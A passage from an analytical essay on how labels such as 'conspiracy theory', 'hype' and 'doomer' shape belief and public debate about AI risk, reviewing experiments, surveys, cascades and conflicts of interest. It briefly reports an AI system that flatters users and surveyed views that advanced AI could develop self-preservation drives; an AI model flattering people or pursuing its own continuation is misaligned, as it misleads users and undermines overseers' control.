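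The label may still affect people who hear it. If speakers use "conspiracy theory" for claims they disbelieve, a listener can at least infer the speaker's opinion from it, and how much weight that opinion deserves depends on what the speaker knows. Like the neighbor's remark about gas reports, the label is no evidence if the speaker applies it to every such claim. Douglas and colleagues suggest that listeners may recognize the label as a skeptic's word and discount it for that reason.

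An experiment under way until July 2027 should help to show whether people call a claim a conspiracy theory because they disbelieve it or because of their politics. Louis-Sidois (2026), in *Labeling (Mis)information*, plans to show between 1,000 and 3,000 French adults short claims about someone secretly doing something harmful. The experiment randomly varies either who the claim accuses or its political source, and respondents then choose whether to call it a conspiracy theory, misinformation, a rumor or credible information. If people use "conspiracy theory" more when they dislike the source, the label is weaker evidence about the claim.

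### Adding a dismissal to the label

Husting, Orr and the philosopher M R. X. Dentith answered Wood in *Does the Phrase "Conspiracy Theory" Matter?* (Dentith, Husting and Orr, 2023). They complained that later writers cited Wood in passing as if he had settled the matter. One had even cited him in support of the opposite conclusion.

They also argued that Wood had tested something narrower than what earlier scholars had in mind. A word can lower a person's standing or end a discussion without changing anyone's belief. A survey also leaves out much of what might give the word its force, such as who says it, to whom and in what tone. Wood's participants saw the label once, in an anonymous survey, attached to a foreign scandal in which they had little stake. Dentith and colleagues describe the label as appearing midway through the article, but Wood's own account puts it in the headline, where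 readers were less likely to miss it.

Their own experiment used the claim that Lee Harvey Oswald did not act alone in killing President Kennedy, which most Americans know and many believe. They expected opinions about it to be hard to shift. Each of 1,000 American adults saw one of three statements and responded on a slider from 0 (certainly false) to 10 (certainly true).

| Statement, in short | People | Average support for the claim | Strong support | Weak support |
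|---|---|---|---|---|
| Others besides Oswald were involved | 335 | 6.25 | 47.8% | 15.5% |
| The "conspiracy theory" is justified: others were involved | 327 | 6.22 | 51.4% | 16.5% |
| The unjustified belief that others were involved is just another conspiracy theory | 338 | 4.79 | 29.6% | 37.0% |

The first two groups hardly differed. In the third, average support was about half a standard deviation lower, a far bigger gap than any in Wood's experiments. Dentith and colleagues conclude, in agreement with Wood, that merely calling something a conspiracy theory has no demonstrable effect. They also conclude that dismissing it as "just" a conspiracy theory does lower support.

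But the third statement differs from the first in more than the label. It also calls the belief "unjustified", adds the words "just another" and reverses the direction of the question. Participants who believed that others were involved had to mark this statement false, and the researchers then flipped the scores so that a high number again meant support for the claim.

A tired participant might give a 6 to any statement that sounds reasonable. That answer counts as a 6 for belief in the claim if they saw the first statement, but as a 4 if they saw the third, whose scores are flipped, even though their belief is the same. Before the flip, the average answer to the third statement was about 5.2, so participants leaned slightly toward "true" whichever statement they saw. Dentith and colleagues acknowledge that this was the last question in a long survey and that probably few people thought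 carefully about the wording. A fourth group rating the statement "Oswald acted alone" would have shown how much of the drop came from reversing the question.

The second statement doesn't isolate the label's effect either, because it also says the theory is justified, which could cancel any harm the label does. The experiment shows that changing the wording can produce very different answers about a familiar claim, but it can't show how much the label contributed.

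### Claims, speakers and sample sizes

Familiarity with the claim doesn't explain why the results differ. Wood found no effect on familiar claims or on an invented one, and the drop in the Kennedy experiment was for a very familiar claim. Wood suggests instead that the label might matter most in ambiguous cases. Readers may apply the label themselves to a story about hidden UFOs, and they may reject it for a story about misused campaign money because that looks like ordinary politics. None of these experiments set out to test the claims in between, which people don't yet know how to classify.

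Who applies the label may also matter. Wood's participants got the label from an unnamed headline writer, and Douglas and colleagues' participants got it from the survey itself. *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (2024) compared four sources of warning labels on false information: a platform, a crowd of users, fact checkers and an AI system. Labels from all four lowered trust in the information, and the AI's were slightly more effective overall. The effect of the other three depended on how much people already trusted news organizations. However, these labels were warnings that the content was false, which is a more specific charge than "conspiracy theory" or "hype".

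Specific accusations can also make true information less credible. In *It's Nothing but a Deepfake!* (2023), Hameleers and Marquart showed 788 Dutch adults a real video of the politician Frans Timmermans talking about the European Union's climate policy. Some then read an invented fact-check, which said either that the video contained inaccurate claims or that it was a deepfake, a video fabricated with AI. Both versions made the video less credible, and the effect lasted at least three days. Support for the climate policy did not change significantly.

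Participants found the deepfake accusation less believable than the milder charge of inaccuracy, yet it damaged the video's credibility about as much. In an earlier test with 108 people, credibility averaged 4.37 out of 7 with no fact-check, 3.84 after the charge of inaccuracy and 3.78 after the deepfake charge. The main result needs some caution, because two groups that had seen the same material in the first round also rated the video differently. Hameleers and Marquart also used a trusted format, the fact-check, to give readers apparent reasons to doubt the video, whereas a dismissive label gives no such reasons.

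A label may also help the person who uses it without making the claim less believable. In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) ran five experiments with more than 15,000 Americans, who read or watched reports of real political scandals. Some then saw a reply in which the politician falsely called the story fake. These replies raised support for the politician when the scandal was reported in text, but mostly did not when it was shown on video. They did not consistently lower belief in the scandal, and the result depended on how the researchers measured belief.

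This supports Dentith and colleagues' point that belief is only one of the things a label might change. Wood similarly suggested that calling someone a "conspiracy theorist" may hurt that person more than calling a theory a "conspiracy theory" hurts the theory. His mock article mentioned people who took the accusations seriously and demanded an investigation, but he asked participants to rate only the accusations. They also answered anonymously, so they had no reason to worry about what their friends would think. *Call it a conspiracy* (2024) also notes that the label may make people less willing to voice a belief without making them give it up.

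The simplest explanation for the failure to find an effect is that the effect is real but small. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found small effects of labelling among 2,610 participants who discussed a real personal dilemma with an AI system that flattered them. Labels disclosing the flattery lowered trust in the system by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations and had little effect on how much its advice influenced participants.

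If calling a claim a "conspiracy theory" lowers belief in it by a tenth of a standard deviation, an experiment the size of Wood's second one would miss the effect about seven times in ten. Detecting it four times in five would take about 1,570 people in each group. An effect that small might still matter if people hear the label hundreds of times, but none of these experiments measured the effect of repeating it.

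### Testing "hype" and "doomer" on AI warnings

No published experiment appears to have tested whether calling a warning about AI "hype", "doomer" talk or "alarmist" makes people believe it less. The results for "conspiracy theory" may not carry over. Someone who hears a warning called hype could lower their estimate of the danger without rejecting the warning altogether, and a rating of agreement might miss that. Calling someone a "doomer" criticizes the person, so it might first change how people judge the speaker.

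Beliefs about AI risk can change quickly, at least among newcomers. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people at Harvard before and after a talk and discussion about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that Soares co-wrote. Of the 89 people who completed both surveys, those who knew little about the subject changed their views most. Sixty percent of them raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it. Among self-described experts, nobody raised their estimate and 20 percent lowered it. The audience chose to attend and there was no comparison group, so the survey can't show what changed people's minds, but it suggests that a test of labels should include newcomers and record how much each participant already knows.

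In such a test, all participants would read the same warning from a former AI researcher and estimate the probability, from 0 to 100 percent, that the danger is real. Each would then read one of four replies from the same commentator: an unrelated remark, a plain statement of disagreement, a reply that calls the warning hype without giving a reason, or a reply that gives a reason without using a label. Participants would then estimate the probability again, rate the researcher's credibility and choose whether to open a page of evidence.

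The key comparison is between the label and plain disagreement, because a label also tells readers that the commentator disagrees, which might lower belief by itself. Comparing the label only with no comment would mix the two effects. Every group should also answer the same question, worded in the same direction, so that no scores need to be reversed. Separate groups could test "doomer" and "alarmist" in the same way.

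Researchers could then vary the evidence. Half the participants might read a warning that describes a documented failure in a safety test, while the other half read one based only on the researcher's fears. If the label "hype" lowered belief in both warnings equally, readers would be reacting to the word regardless of the evidence. If it lowered belief only in the poorly supported warning, the label might be prompting them to look more carefully at the evidence. Other versions could use a commentator whom participants trust or distrust, or tell participants they will have to defend their answers in front of others.

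The four basic groups would need about 6,300 people altogether to detect an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation. If estimates had a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, that effect would be a fall in the average from, say, 40 to 37 percent. Researchers might need fewer people because each participant gives an estimate before and after the reply, so they could subtract much of the variation between people.

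## How labels discourage people from speaking and checking

A dismissive label can affect a debate even if it changes nobody's mind. Scientists and officials usually discuss dangers under their own names, unlike the anonymous participants in the belief experiments. Some may keep quiet about a worry, or avoid looking into it, because of what others would call them.

### Ten experts, six of them worried

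Suppose ten experts study a possible danger and six are worried. Commentators start calling such worries doom-mongering. A worried expert who speaks up now risks ridicule and perhaps losing a grant or a promotion, so only two of the six go public.

If six of ten experts are worried but four of those six keep quiet to avoid mockery, a journalist who counts warnings and takes silence for disagreement will conclude that only two of the ten are worried. The impression may be worse if the four unworried experts speak freely, since nobody mocks them for it. Even a journalist who ignored the silent experts would then count four to two against the worry, when six of the ten share it.

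An expert's silence is weaker evidence of disagreement than the journalist supposes. In this group, a worried expert stays silent with probability 4/6 and an unworried one always does, so the likelihood ratio is 4/6, or about 0.67. Silence therefore lowers the odds that a given expert is worried from 6:4 to 4:4. Treating silence as disagreement means using a likelihood ratio of zero, which would be correct only if every worried expert spoke.

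The chain can break at any step. Experts with secure jobs may not care what anyone calls them, and a journalist may know that people in the field are holding back. The six may also be wrong about the danger, in which case the label has kept a mistake out of the newspapers, but it would have kept out a sound warning just as well.

### Turning from the claim to the speaker

Husting and Orr (2007) argue in *Dangerous Machinery*, the article whose thesis Wood set out to test, that calling someone a "conspiracy theorist" threatens their standing by "going meta". Instead of answering a question, the respondent challenges the questioner's motives, competence or right to ask it, and the questioner then has to defend themselves. They argue that this works whether or not the questioner ever alleged a conspiracy, and that it excludes the questioner from the group of people whose questions deserve an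 answer.

Researchers collected all 114 *New York Times* articles from 2000 to 2005 with "conspiracy theory" or "conspiracy theorist" in the title or opening paragraph, and added academic texts. The largest group, 27 articles, was about claims of bias in sports, and 26 were about politics. Some writers paired the label with words such as "wingnut" or "paranoid". Others misstated the claim or compared it to something plainly absurd.

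Husting and Orr interpret every use of the label in their material as a way to avoid addressing the claim itself. Such a uniform reading calls for caution, because they did not use a formal coding scheme and say they chose examples for illustration rather than as a random sample. A columnist who jokes about fans with a theory about the referees is probably not silencing anyone. A collection of articles also does not show whether the people in them later withdrew from public argument.

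Husting and Orr accept that some claims people call conspiracy theories are false. They object to deciding that a claim is false without investigating it, and point out that Watergate, the Iran-Contra affair and the Enron scandal all led to convictions for criminal conspiracy.

In experiments published in 2018, Anthony Lantian and colleagues found that people expected others to think badly of them, and feared social exclusion, if they defended a conspiracy theory. This is a plausible motive for silence, though someone who expects rejection may speak anyway. People may also expect rejection because the theory itself is offensive, in which case they would expect it even without the label.

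### How silence spreads

One person's silence can make the next person less willing to speak. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) describes how this happens in an availability cascade, which Lichtenberg saw as a possible explanation for the reaction to Coxon's post. An availability cascade combines two processes. In an informational cascade, people who know little about a question adopt the belief that others seem to hold. In a reputational cascade, people say whatever will earn approval, regardless of what they believe.

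They illustrate the informational kind with an abandoned waste dump. Ames says the dump is dangerous. Barr has doubts but goes along with Ames, and Cotton, who would have dismissed the idea as silly, takes it seriously because two people now believe it. Two more people follow, so all five end up agreeing, mostly because of what Ames said.

A reputational cascade can begin because dissenters have to explain themselves more than others do. At Love Canal, a neighborhood in New York State built around a chemical dump, opponents of emergency action would have had to justify their position at length, while supporters would not. Some skeptics therefore kept quiet or voiced support to be left alone. The remaining skeptics met fewer people who shared their doubts and began to wonder what they had missed. Kuran and Sunstein call this loss of opposing voices an "unavailability cascade", in which people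 at first hide their doubts and eventually no longer have them.

Their main cases are scares they consider exaggerated, including Love Canal and Alar, a chemical growers used on apples. In those cases people were under pressure to show alarm, and an official who urged calm risked being called "weak on the environment". But they add that the same process can hide a serious danger. If people who stress how serious global warming is get treated as fanatics, others who privately agree may keep quiet, and support for action builds more slowly.

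The same person can face both pressures. Kuran and Sunstein imagine a graduate student who plays down a toxic spill in front of skeptical advisers and then exaggerates it to reporters looking for a story. If AI insiders do the same, Coxon could be right that they understate their fears, and critics of "doom marketing" could also be right that they exaggerate them.

A label that makes people slightly more reluctant to speak can have a large effect when they wait for one another. Suppose that two of the six worried experts will speak whatever happens, the third will speak once two others have, the fourth once three have, and so on. All six end up speaking. But if the label makes each of the last four want one more ally before speaking, the third expert waits for three others and only the first two speak, even though the evidence and the experts' beliefs are the same. Kuran and Sunstein similarly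 argue that the same people and facts can produce vastly different outcomes, depending on the first reports.

Kuran and Sunstein's theory doesn't predict which way a particular debate will go, and some people don't respond to pressure as it suggests. Kuran and Sunstein note that a few even welcome general disapproval if it raises their standing among fellow dissidents. Being called a doomer, for example, might earn someone respect among people who fear AI. If the label silences moderates and encourages the most committed, outsiders will hear mostly extreme warnings and may conclude that the label was accurate.

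Kuran and Sunstein recommend that governments pay special attention to anonymous polls, which let people express unpopular views safely. Pollsters could ask experts what they believe, what they have said in public and what they think their colleagues believe. In the example above, six would report being worried and two would report having said so publicly. Pollsters would also need to ask why some worried experts had kept quiet, to show that the label, rather than lack of time or interest, explained the difference. Private messages can also reveal a gap between what people believe and what they say in public, as they did with some scientists' doubts about the origin of COVID.

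### Climate scientists and the fear of crying wolf

Critics had accused climate scientists of alarmism for two decades. To test the charge, Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) compared past predictions with what followed in *Climate change prediction*. In 2001 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, projected that sea level would rise by less than 2 millimeters a year on average. It rose by 3.3 millimeters a year from 1993 to 2006. Temperatures from 1990 onward rose at a rate in the upper part of the projected range. The IPCC's first report had predicted more warming and more sea-level rise than followed, but Brysse and colleagues found more understatement than exaggeration in the later reports. They call this tendency to understate "erring on the side of least drama".

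In one of their cases, scientists became more cautious after being accused of alarmism. In February 1992, NASA scientists who had measured high levels of an ozone-destroying chemical over the Arctic warned that a major ozone hole might open that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected, and no hole appeared. The *Washington Times* accused NASA of crying wolf for ideological reasons, and a scientist at another federal agency implied that the work was "Chicken Little research". A NASA spokesman then said the agency would issue no more press releases "until we have a complete story to tell". In the winter of 2010 to 2011, an Arctic hole formed that was comparable to those over Antarctica in some years.

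Between 2008 and 2011, members of the team also interviewed ozone and ice-sheet scientists. Jonathan Shanklin, who helped discover the Antarctic ozone hole, suggested that the IPCC's published projections of future climate were often milder than scientists' best guesses, because scientists feared losing credibility by crying wolf. Neil Harris, who had contributed to two IPCC reports, thought the reports had underemphasized the more extreme possibilities. He partly blamed the fossil fuel industry's attacks on Ben Santer, the lead author of the 1995 chapter that attributed global warming to human activity. These are two scientists' impressions of why their colleagues held back, so they are suggestive at most.

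Brysse and colleagues attribute the understatement less to fear of the label than to the scientific ideal of restraint, which makes a dramatic conclusion seem to need extra evidence. In the 1980s many geologists resisted the theory that a meteorite had killed off the dinosaurs, partly because it was so dramatic, although no industry or political party stood to lose from it. Fear explains less because the attacks were concentrated in the United States, while the IPCC draws on scientists from all over the world, and because the understatement began before some of the worst attacks. In climate science both restraint and fear of attack encourage understatement, so it is hard to say how much each contributes.

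Caution can also affect which possibilities appear in an official estimate. In its 2007 report, the IPCC projected a sea-level rise of 0.18 to 0.59 meters by 2100. It left out any future acceleration in polar ice-sheet flow because its models of it were unreliable. Soon afterward, some scientists produced estimates as high as two meters. Several scientists who wrote the report told the interviewers they had made the best judgement possible at the time, and nothing suggests they were avoiding a label. The IPCC stated the omission openly, but a reader who saw only the range could easily have thought it had considered faster ice loss and ruled it out. The journalist in the earlier example misreads experts' silence in the same way.

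### Answering critics before they speak

A speaker can also discourage listeners from checking by telling them in advance what the other side will say. The philosopher Endre Begby calls this evidential pre-emption, and its basic form is "my opponents will tell you that q; but I say p".

The tactic relies on trust. Begby (2021), in *Evidential Preemption*, observes that a listener who is justified in believing a speaker can generally also assume that the speaker considered a large and representative sample of the evidence. If the speaker mentions the opposing view and still rejects it, the listener may suppose that the speaker has already weighed it, so an opponent who later expresses that view seems to add nothing new. SFU's *Evidential Preemption* (2021), an article from Begby's university, describes the tactic as undercutting opposing views without offering any additional argument or evidence.

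Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a danger is real. An independent critic would call the danger overblown with probability 0.8 if it is not real and 0.4 if it is. The critic's saying so has a likelihood ratio of 0.5, so it should lower the listener's estimate to about 33 percent. But suppose someone has already told the listener, "Critics will say this is overblown, because they are in denial." A listener who accepts this thinks the critic would say the same thing whether or not the danger was real. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and the estimate stays at 50 percent, even though the accusation of denial gave the listener no evidence about the danger.

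People on both sides of the AI dispute can discredit claims before an audience hears them. A skeptic might say that AI companies will keep announcing the end of the world because fear sells their products. An audience that accepts this will discount every later warning from a company, including a true one. Yampolskiy's phrase "AI risk denialism" could similarly lead people who have not yet heard from the doubters to see each calm expert as another case of denial.

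Coxon also told readers which objection to expect by saying that the resignation was "not a marketing stunt". The denial alone is almost no evidence either way, because someone carrying out a marketing stunt could have written the same words. The later statement that Coxon had left before any Anthropic shares vested is more useful because it is specific enough to check.

Butzer (2024), in *Against Evidential Preemption*, finds it plausible that people often use this tactic. Begby makes the more controversial claim that pre-emption can change how a listener *ought* to treat the opponents' testimony. That depends on whether the speaker deserves the listener's trust. A speaker who has studied the critics' case may have good grounds for discounting it, but one who has only heard that the critics are in denial does not. At most, pre-emption gives the listener a reason to discount claims that rest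 on the critic's word. If the critic produces a test result or finds a mistake in the argument, the listener can check it regardless of the critic's state of mind. Predicting an objection and answering it is ordinary good argument, because it gives listeners something to check.

### What AI experts know and what worries them

If labels discourage people from examining a view, those who dismiss it might know less about it. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe), Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts about their beliefs and their knowledge of AI safety. Field notes that online debate had descended into name-calling, with terms such as "doomer" and "accelerationist" (someone who wants faster AI development), but did not ask the experts whether such names had put anyone off speaking or reading.

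Seventy-seven percent of the experts agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth must have agreed with both, which is consistent because a risk can be exaggerated and still deserve attention. Field found that respondents tended either to see AI as a controllable tool that people can turn off if it misbehaves, or to see future AI as an agent that may develop drives of its own.

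Many respondents were unfamiliar with AI safety terms such as "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Sixty-three percent had at most heard of the term, and 21 percent said they knew it well or fairly well. People more familiar with it were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), with familiarity accounting for only about 5 percent of the variation in that belief.

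The difference was larger for "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people. Among those familiar with the term, 15 percent agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41 percent of the rest. The familiar group was less than a quarter of the sample, so the 15 percent is only a few people.

Field suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the safety literature than from disagreement with it, but a correlation can't establish that. People who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety, so their concern may have come first. Skeptics may also have heard the main argument and found it weak without ever learning its technical name. People don't need to know the name to accept the idea, since 51 percent agreed that sufficiently advanced AI would develop drives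 for self-preservation and control.

Profession could also explain part of the correlation. About 9 percent of respondents worked on AI safety, and they knew the terms and worried more. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. Most of them came from the Cambridge ERA:AI fellowship, which also funded the study. About 10 percent of the 1,090 people Field emailed responded, and people interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond.

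Labels may contribute to the pattern. A machine-learning researcher who has heard that AI safety is for doomers may never read a paper on it, and so never learn whether the arguments are good. The survey results are consistent with this, but they would look the same if researchers had ignored the papers because they were busy or thought the subject too speculative.

Another part of the survey provides some evidence about Field's explanation. Each respondent read one of four short passages, chosen at random: a summary of the alignment problem by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, an older warning about technology in general, a vivid account of the near future of AI, or a news article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. If ignorance were the main source of skepticism, the warnings might have changed more minds than the news article. Opinions barely changed in any group, unlike those of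 the newcomers at the Harvard event. But people can't become familiar with a field by reading for less than five minutes. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per passage, which is too few to rule out a modest effect.

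## What a speaker's motives show about a warning

Critics who describe warnings about AI as hype or fear-mongering usually have a theory of why someone would exaggerate the danger. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) describes three such theories about AI companies and argues that all are clearly false. Some are more plausible than he allows. But even if a company gains from frightening people, the danger may still be real.

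### Three reasons to exaggerate

The simplest theory is that calling a technology dangerous advertises its power. Customers may reason that a system able to kill everyone can also handle routine work such as their accounts. David Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, cites the financial columnist Matt Levine, who has repeatedly pointed out that Sam Altman's talk of a technology powerful enough to end the world is a very good sales pitch.

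Other critics suspect that companies talk about distant dangers to distract people from present harms. A newspaper that covers human extinction has less space for plagiarism or the water that data centers use. A 2023 *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday while AI was already causing problems. *Big bang, low bar* reports that the editorial called "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive.

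Alexander considers regulatory capture the most popular theory: if AI is dangerous, perhaps only a few large companies should be allowed to build it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes George Stigler, the economist who formalized the idea of capture, as writing that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry". It also cites Thomas Metcalf's argument that AI is especially prone to capture because the technology changes quickly, a few firms hold most of the resources, and regulators know less than the companies do. The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026) gives an older example: in 40 years, the US Civil Aeronautics Board never approved a new major long-distance airline.

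Cory Doctorow (2026), in *AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products*, explains why AI companies might badly want this kind of protection. Customers can easily switch chatbots, and the makers of AI gadgets he asked all said they could change suppliers with a click if theirs raised its prices. A company that spends billions on a better model keeps its customers only until a rival releases a better one, then has to spend billions again. The companies could agree not to compete, but antitrust law forbids that. Such a pact would also leave the market to Chinese models that customers can run on their own computers, which Doctorow puts only four months behind the American ones. He argues that fear of superintelligence could solve both problems by persuading the government to permit a pact and keep the Chinese models out.

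### What an interested warning is worth

Suppose a listener thinks a danger has a 10 percent chance of being real, and then hears a warning about it from an expert with nothing to gain. The expert would have an 80 percent chance of giving the warning if the danger were real and a 20 percent chance if it were not. Among 100 such dangers, 10 are real, and the expert warns about 8 of those. The expert also warns about 18 of the 90 that are not real. So 8 of the 26 warnings are correct, and the listener should now put the probability at about 31 percent.

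A speaker who profits from warning might warn with probability 0.9 if the danger were real and 0.8 if it were not. Among the same 100 dangers, this speaker warns about 9 that are real and 72 that are not. Since 9 of the 81 warnings are correct, a warning raises the probability that a danger is real from 10 percent to about 11 percent. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.8, or 1.125, compared with 4 for the disinterested expert.

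A listener who thought the speaker had nothing to gain should therefore lower the estimate from 31 to 11 percent on learning about the profit. Critics who point out a conflict of interest are right to expect a large drop. But the estimate should not fall below the original 10 percent, because the profit gives the speaker a reason to warn of the danger whether or not it is real, and does not affect what the technology can do.

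A warning from a speaker with a stake in the matter should lower a listener's estimate of the danger only if the speaker is less likely to warn when the danger is real than when it isn't. For example, firms with truly hazardous products might keep quiet for fear of lawsuits, while firms with harmless ones boast about the danger to seem impressive. If they warn with probability 0.3 when the danger is real and 0.6 when it isn't, a warning should lower the listener's estimate from 10 to about 5 percent. A critic who wants to treat an AI company's warning as evidence of safety would have to show that AI companies behave like this. Evidence that they sometimes conceal dangers would not be enough, because the critic would also have to show that they are more likely to announce a danger that doesn't exist than one that does.

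Listeners rarely know whether money motivates a speaker. If the profiteer and the disinterested expert seem equally likely, the listener can average their probabilities of giving a warning, which gives 0.85 if the danger is real and 0.5 if it isn't. A warning then raises the listener's estimate of the danger's probability from 10 to about 16 percent. All of these figures assume the listener has only the speaker's word. If a company publishes a test that outsiders can repeat, outsiders can judge the result without knowing about the company's finances.

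### Alexander's three replies

Alexander first argues that experts without ties to AI companies are just as concerned as those who have them. He cites a 2024 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues. The 1,580 respondents had presented papers at large AI conferences, and most were academics with no company affiliation. More than half gave at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Seventy-two percent wanted AI safety research to have higher priority. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Yann LeCun for work on deep learning, began campaigning about the danger in 2023 without having worked for a major AI company. LeCun, the only one of the three who says he isn't worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion.

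The survey is good evidence against the idea that companies' profits explain the worry, because most respondents had no such profits. It doesn't fully support "just as concerned", since Alexander gives no separate figures for people inside and outside the companies. Field's smaller survey did, and people in industry agreed slightly more than academics that catastrophic risks are overstated. This is the opposite of what one would expect if selling AI made people warn about it. But "industry" may include many people whose employers don't build the most advanced models.

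Alexander also lists people who left the companies to warn about AI. Daniel Kokotajlo quit OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. A warning that costs the speaker money can be strong evidence. If someone would make such a sacrifice with probability 0.3 over a real danger and 0.03 over an imaginary one, the warning would raise the probability that the danger is real from 10 percent to about 53 percent. The 0.03 is the weak point because giving up money shows that people are sincere, but sincere people can be mistaken. The figure would be much higher for someone who was already sure of the danger before seeing any evidence.

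Alexander next argues that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. In October 2013, Amodei discussed the danger of superintelligence with Yudkowsky and others in a debate that survives in a 62-page record. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed then, and Amodei had no job in technology. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he said in a podcast interview that he feared an arms race in which companies neglected safety, and that he hoped they could learn to cooperate. The same year he hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, as a policy adviser. According to a *New Yorker* article that Alexander quotes, Hedley proposed to OpenAI's executives that AI laboratories form a coalition, which would eventually coordinate with an international body modeled on NATO. Hedley recalled that the company's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how they would raise more money and win.

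This history counts against Doctorow's account of where the idea came from. He regards the pact as an escape from ruinous competition in 2026, but Amodei already hoped for one nine years earlier, before he had a company to protect. Commercial interest may still affect how loudly Anthropic now repeats the warning, when it does so, or which rules it asks for.

Finally, Alexander says that a corporate plot to spread fear would be "incredibly dumb". *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to agree. A company that deliberately frightened the public would probably bring more regulation on itself, and executives in the tobacco and energy industries typically played risks down. Many lawmakers did begin calling for regulation after Coxon's resignation, which fits this argument. But the argument is weaker against the theory that a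 company wants rules its rivals can't afford. Alarming regulators would be a foolish way to distract them, but it might be quite a clever way to obtain such rules, as the American airlines' long protection from newcomers suggests.

### Sincere belief and private gain

In his post on Coxon's resignation, Karpf accepts that the warnings are more than marketing and that people in the laboratories believe them. He adds that their sincerity is no reason for anyone else to believe the warnings, and that the warnings produce another round of publicity whatever the speakers intend. So the advertising theory may be right about the warnings' effect even if it is wrong about the speakers' motives.

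People who sincerely fear something can also recommend exactly what would benefit them. Alexander's own position is an example. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) opposes the view that safety-minded companies must unilaterally stop building powerful AI and raise the alarm (SURA is short for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness"). His first choice is a worldwide pause. If that fails, he wants the companies that take safety seriously to be as far ahead as possible, so that they can use their lead for safety research before less careful rivals catch up. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, the cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin (2026) replies that this plan is functionally the same as the openly domineering plans of some American technologists. He says both start from the belief that AI is dangerous and "we are the good guys", and conclude that the good guys should accelerate.

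That is somewhat unfair to Alexander, whose fallback plan includes a joint pause by the leading companies. But Buterin identifies a real difficulty with settling the matter by establishing sincerity. An executive who fears AI and wants to beat the competition can act on both motives with the same decision, and may not look closely at an argument that permits it.

Companies may also select for people who already believe in the danger. *Is AI safety a smokescreen?* (Legum, 2026) reports that Elon Musk said in September that when many people from Anthropic and OpenAI call their models very dangerous, "I think we should believe them". How much their number should count depends on how they came to work there. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 researchers in a field fear a catastrophe, and a company whose founders share the fear hires 50 people, 40 of them from the worried group. Then 80 percent of the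 staff would be worried, compared with 10 percent of the field, even if nobody had learned anything alarming at work.

Karpf makes a version of this argument when he says that practically everyone in AI safety belongs to the Rationalist community, an online movement devoted to clear thinking, whose members have talked one another into the same extreme conclusions. People who persuaded each other provide less evidence than people who reached the same conclusion separately. Two independent experts like the one in the earlier example would raise a 10 percent prior to 64 percent, while a second expert who only trusted the first would leave it at 31 percent. Karpf goes too far when he calls Rationalism "essentially a cult", and his argument doesn't easily explain the views of the conference researchers in Grace's survey. It does apply to insiders, though, and Alexander's evidence about 2013 strengthens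 it. If Amodei was worried before he worked in AI, profit didn't cause the worry, but neither did anything he later saw inside a laboratory. Listeners learn more from insiders who can say what they saw in their work that changed their minds.

Regulatory capture doesn't require anyone to lie. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that firms often shape rules in subtle ways to suit their business, and that this "need not be a corrupt" process. R Street, an American think tank, applies the "Bootlegger and Baptist" theory to AI. The name comes from laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, which Baptists supported on moral grounds and bootleggers supported because they sold more when the shops were shut. In R Street's comparison, AI safety advocates are the Baptists. The theory allows for one person to have both moral and commercial motives, which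 may be the best description of a worried chief executive.

People can influence policy through ideas as well as favors. Leach's *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyzed the hearings that a US Senate subcommittee held on AI in 2023 and 2024. The participants came overwhelmingly from the technology industry, and their accounts of what AI would do shaped how the hearings treated the government's role. A senator who hears mostly from AI developers may adopt their view of the problem even if nobody tried to deceive the committee. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) also criticizes effects rather than motives, arguing that fear of superintelligence is leading to decisions that make the industry more concentrated and less open.

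Regulatory capture concerns what rules do, so people can check for it by reading the rules. Suppose a law requires a $5 million audit. That is 0.05 percent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion, but half for a startup that takes in $10 million. Exempting small developers would remove most of the law's power to exclude them. A rule that made the largest companies wait before using their newest models would mainly burden those companies, unless it also kept rivals from catching up. These effects are the same whether the person who proposed the rule is sincere, self-interested or both.

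Critics also disagree about which proposals would reveal a selfish motive. Legum finds Amodei's September proposals "relatively toothless" and sees no substantive sign that Anthropic is slowing down. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) argues that companies use safety techniques to ward off regulation. Sacks, by contrast, took Anthropic's requests for stricter rules as evidence of regulatory capture. Each suspicion could be right on its own. But a listener who takes weak and strong proposals alike as proof of a selfish motive can learn nothing about a company's motives from its proposals, because no proposal could count in its favor.

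### Whether fear of extinction distracts people

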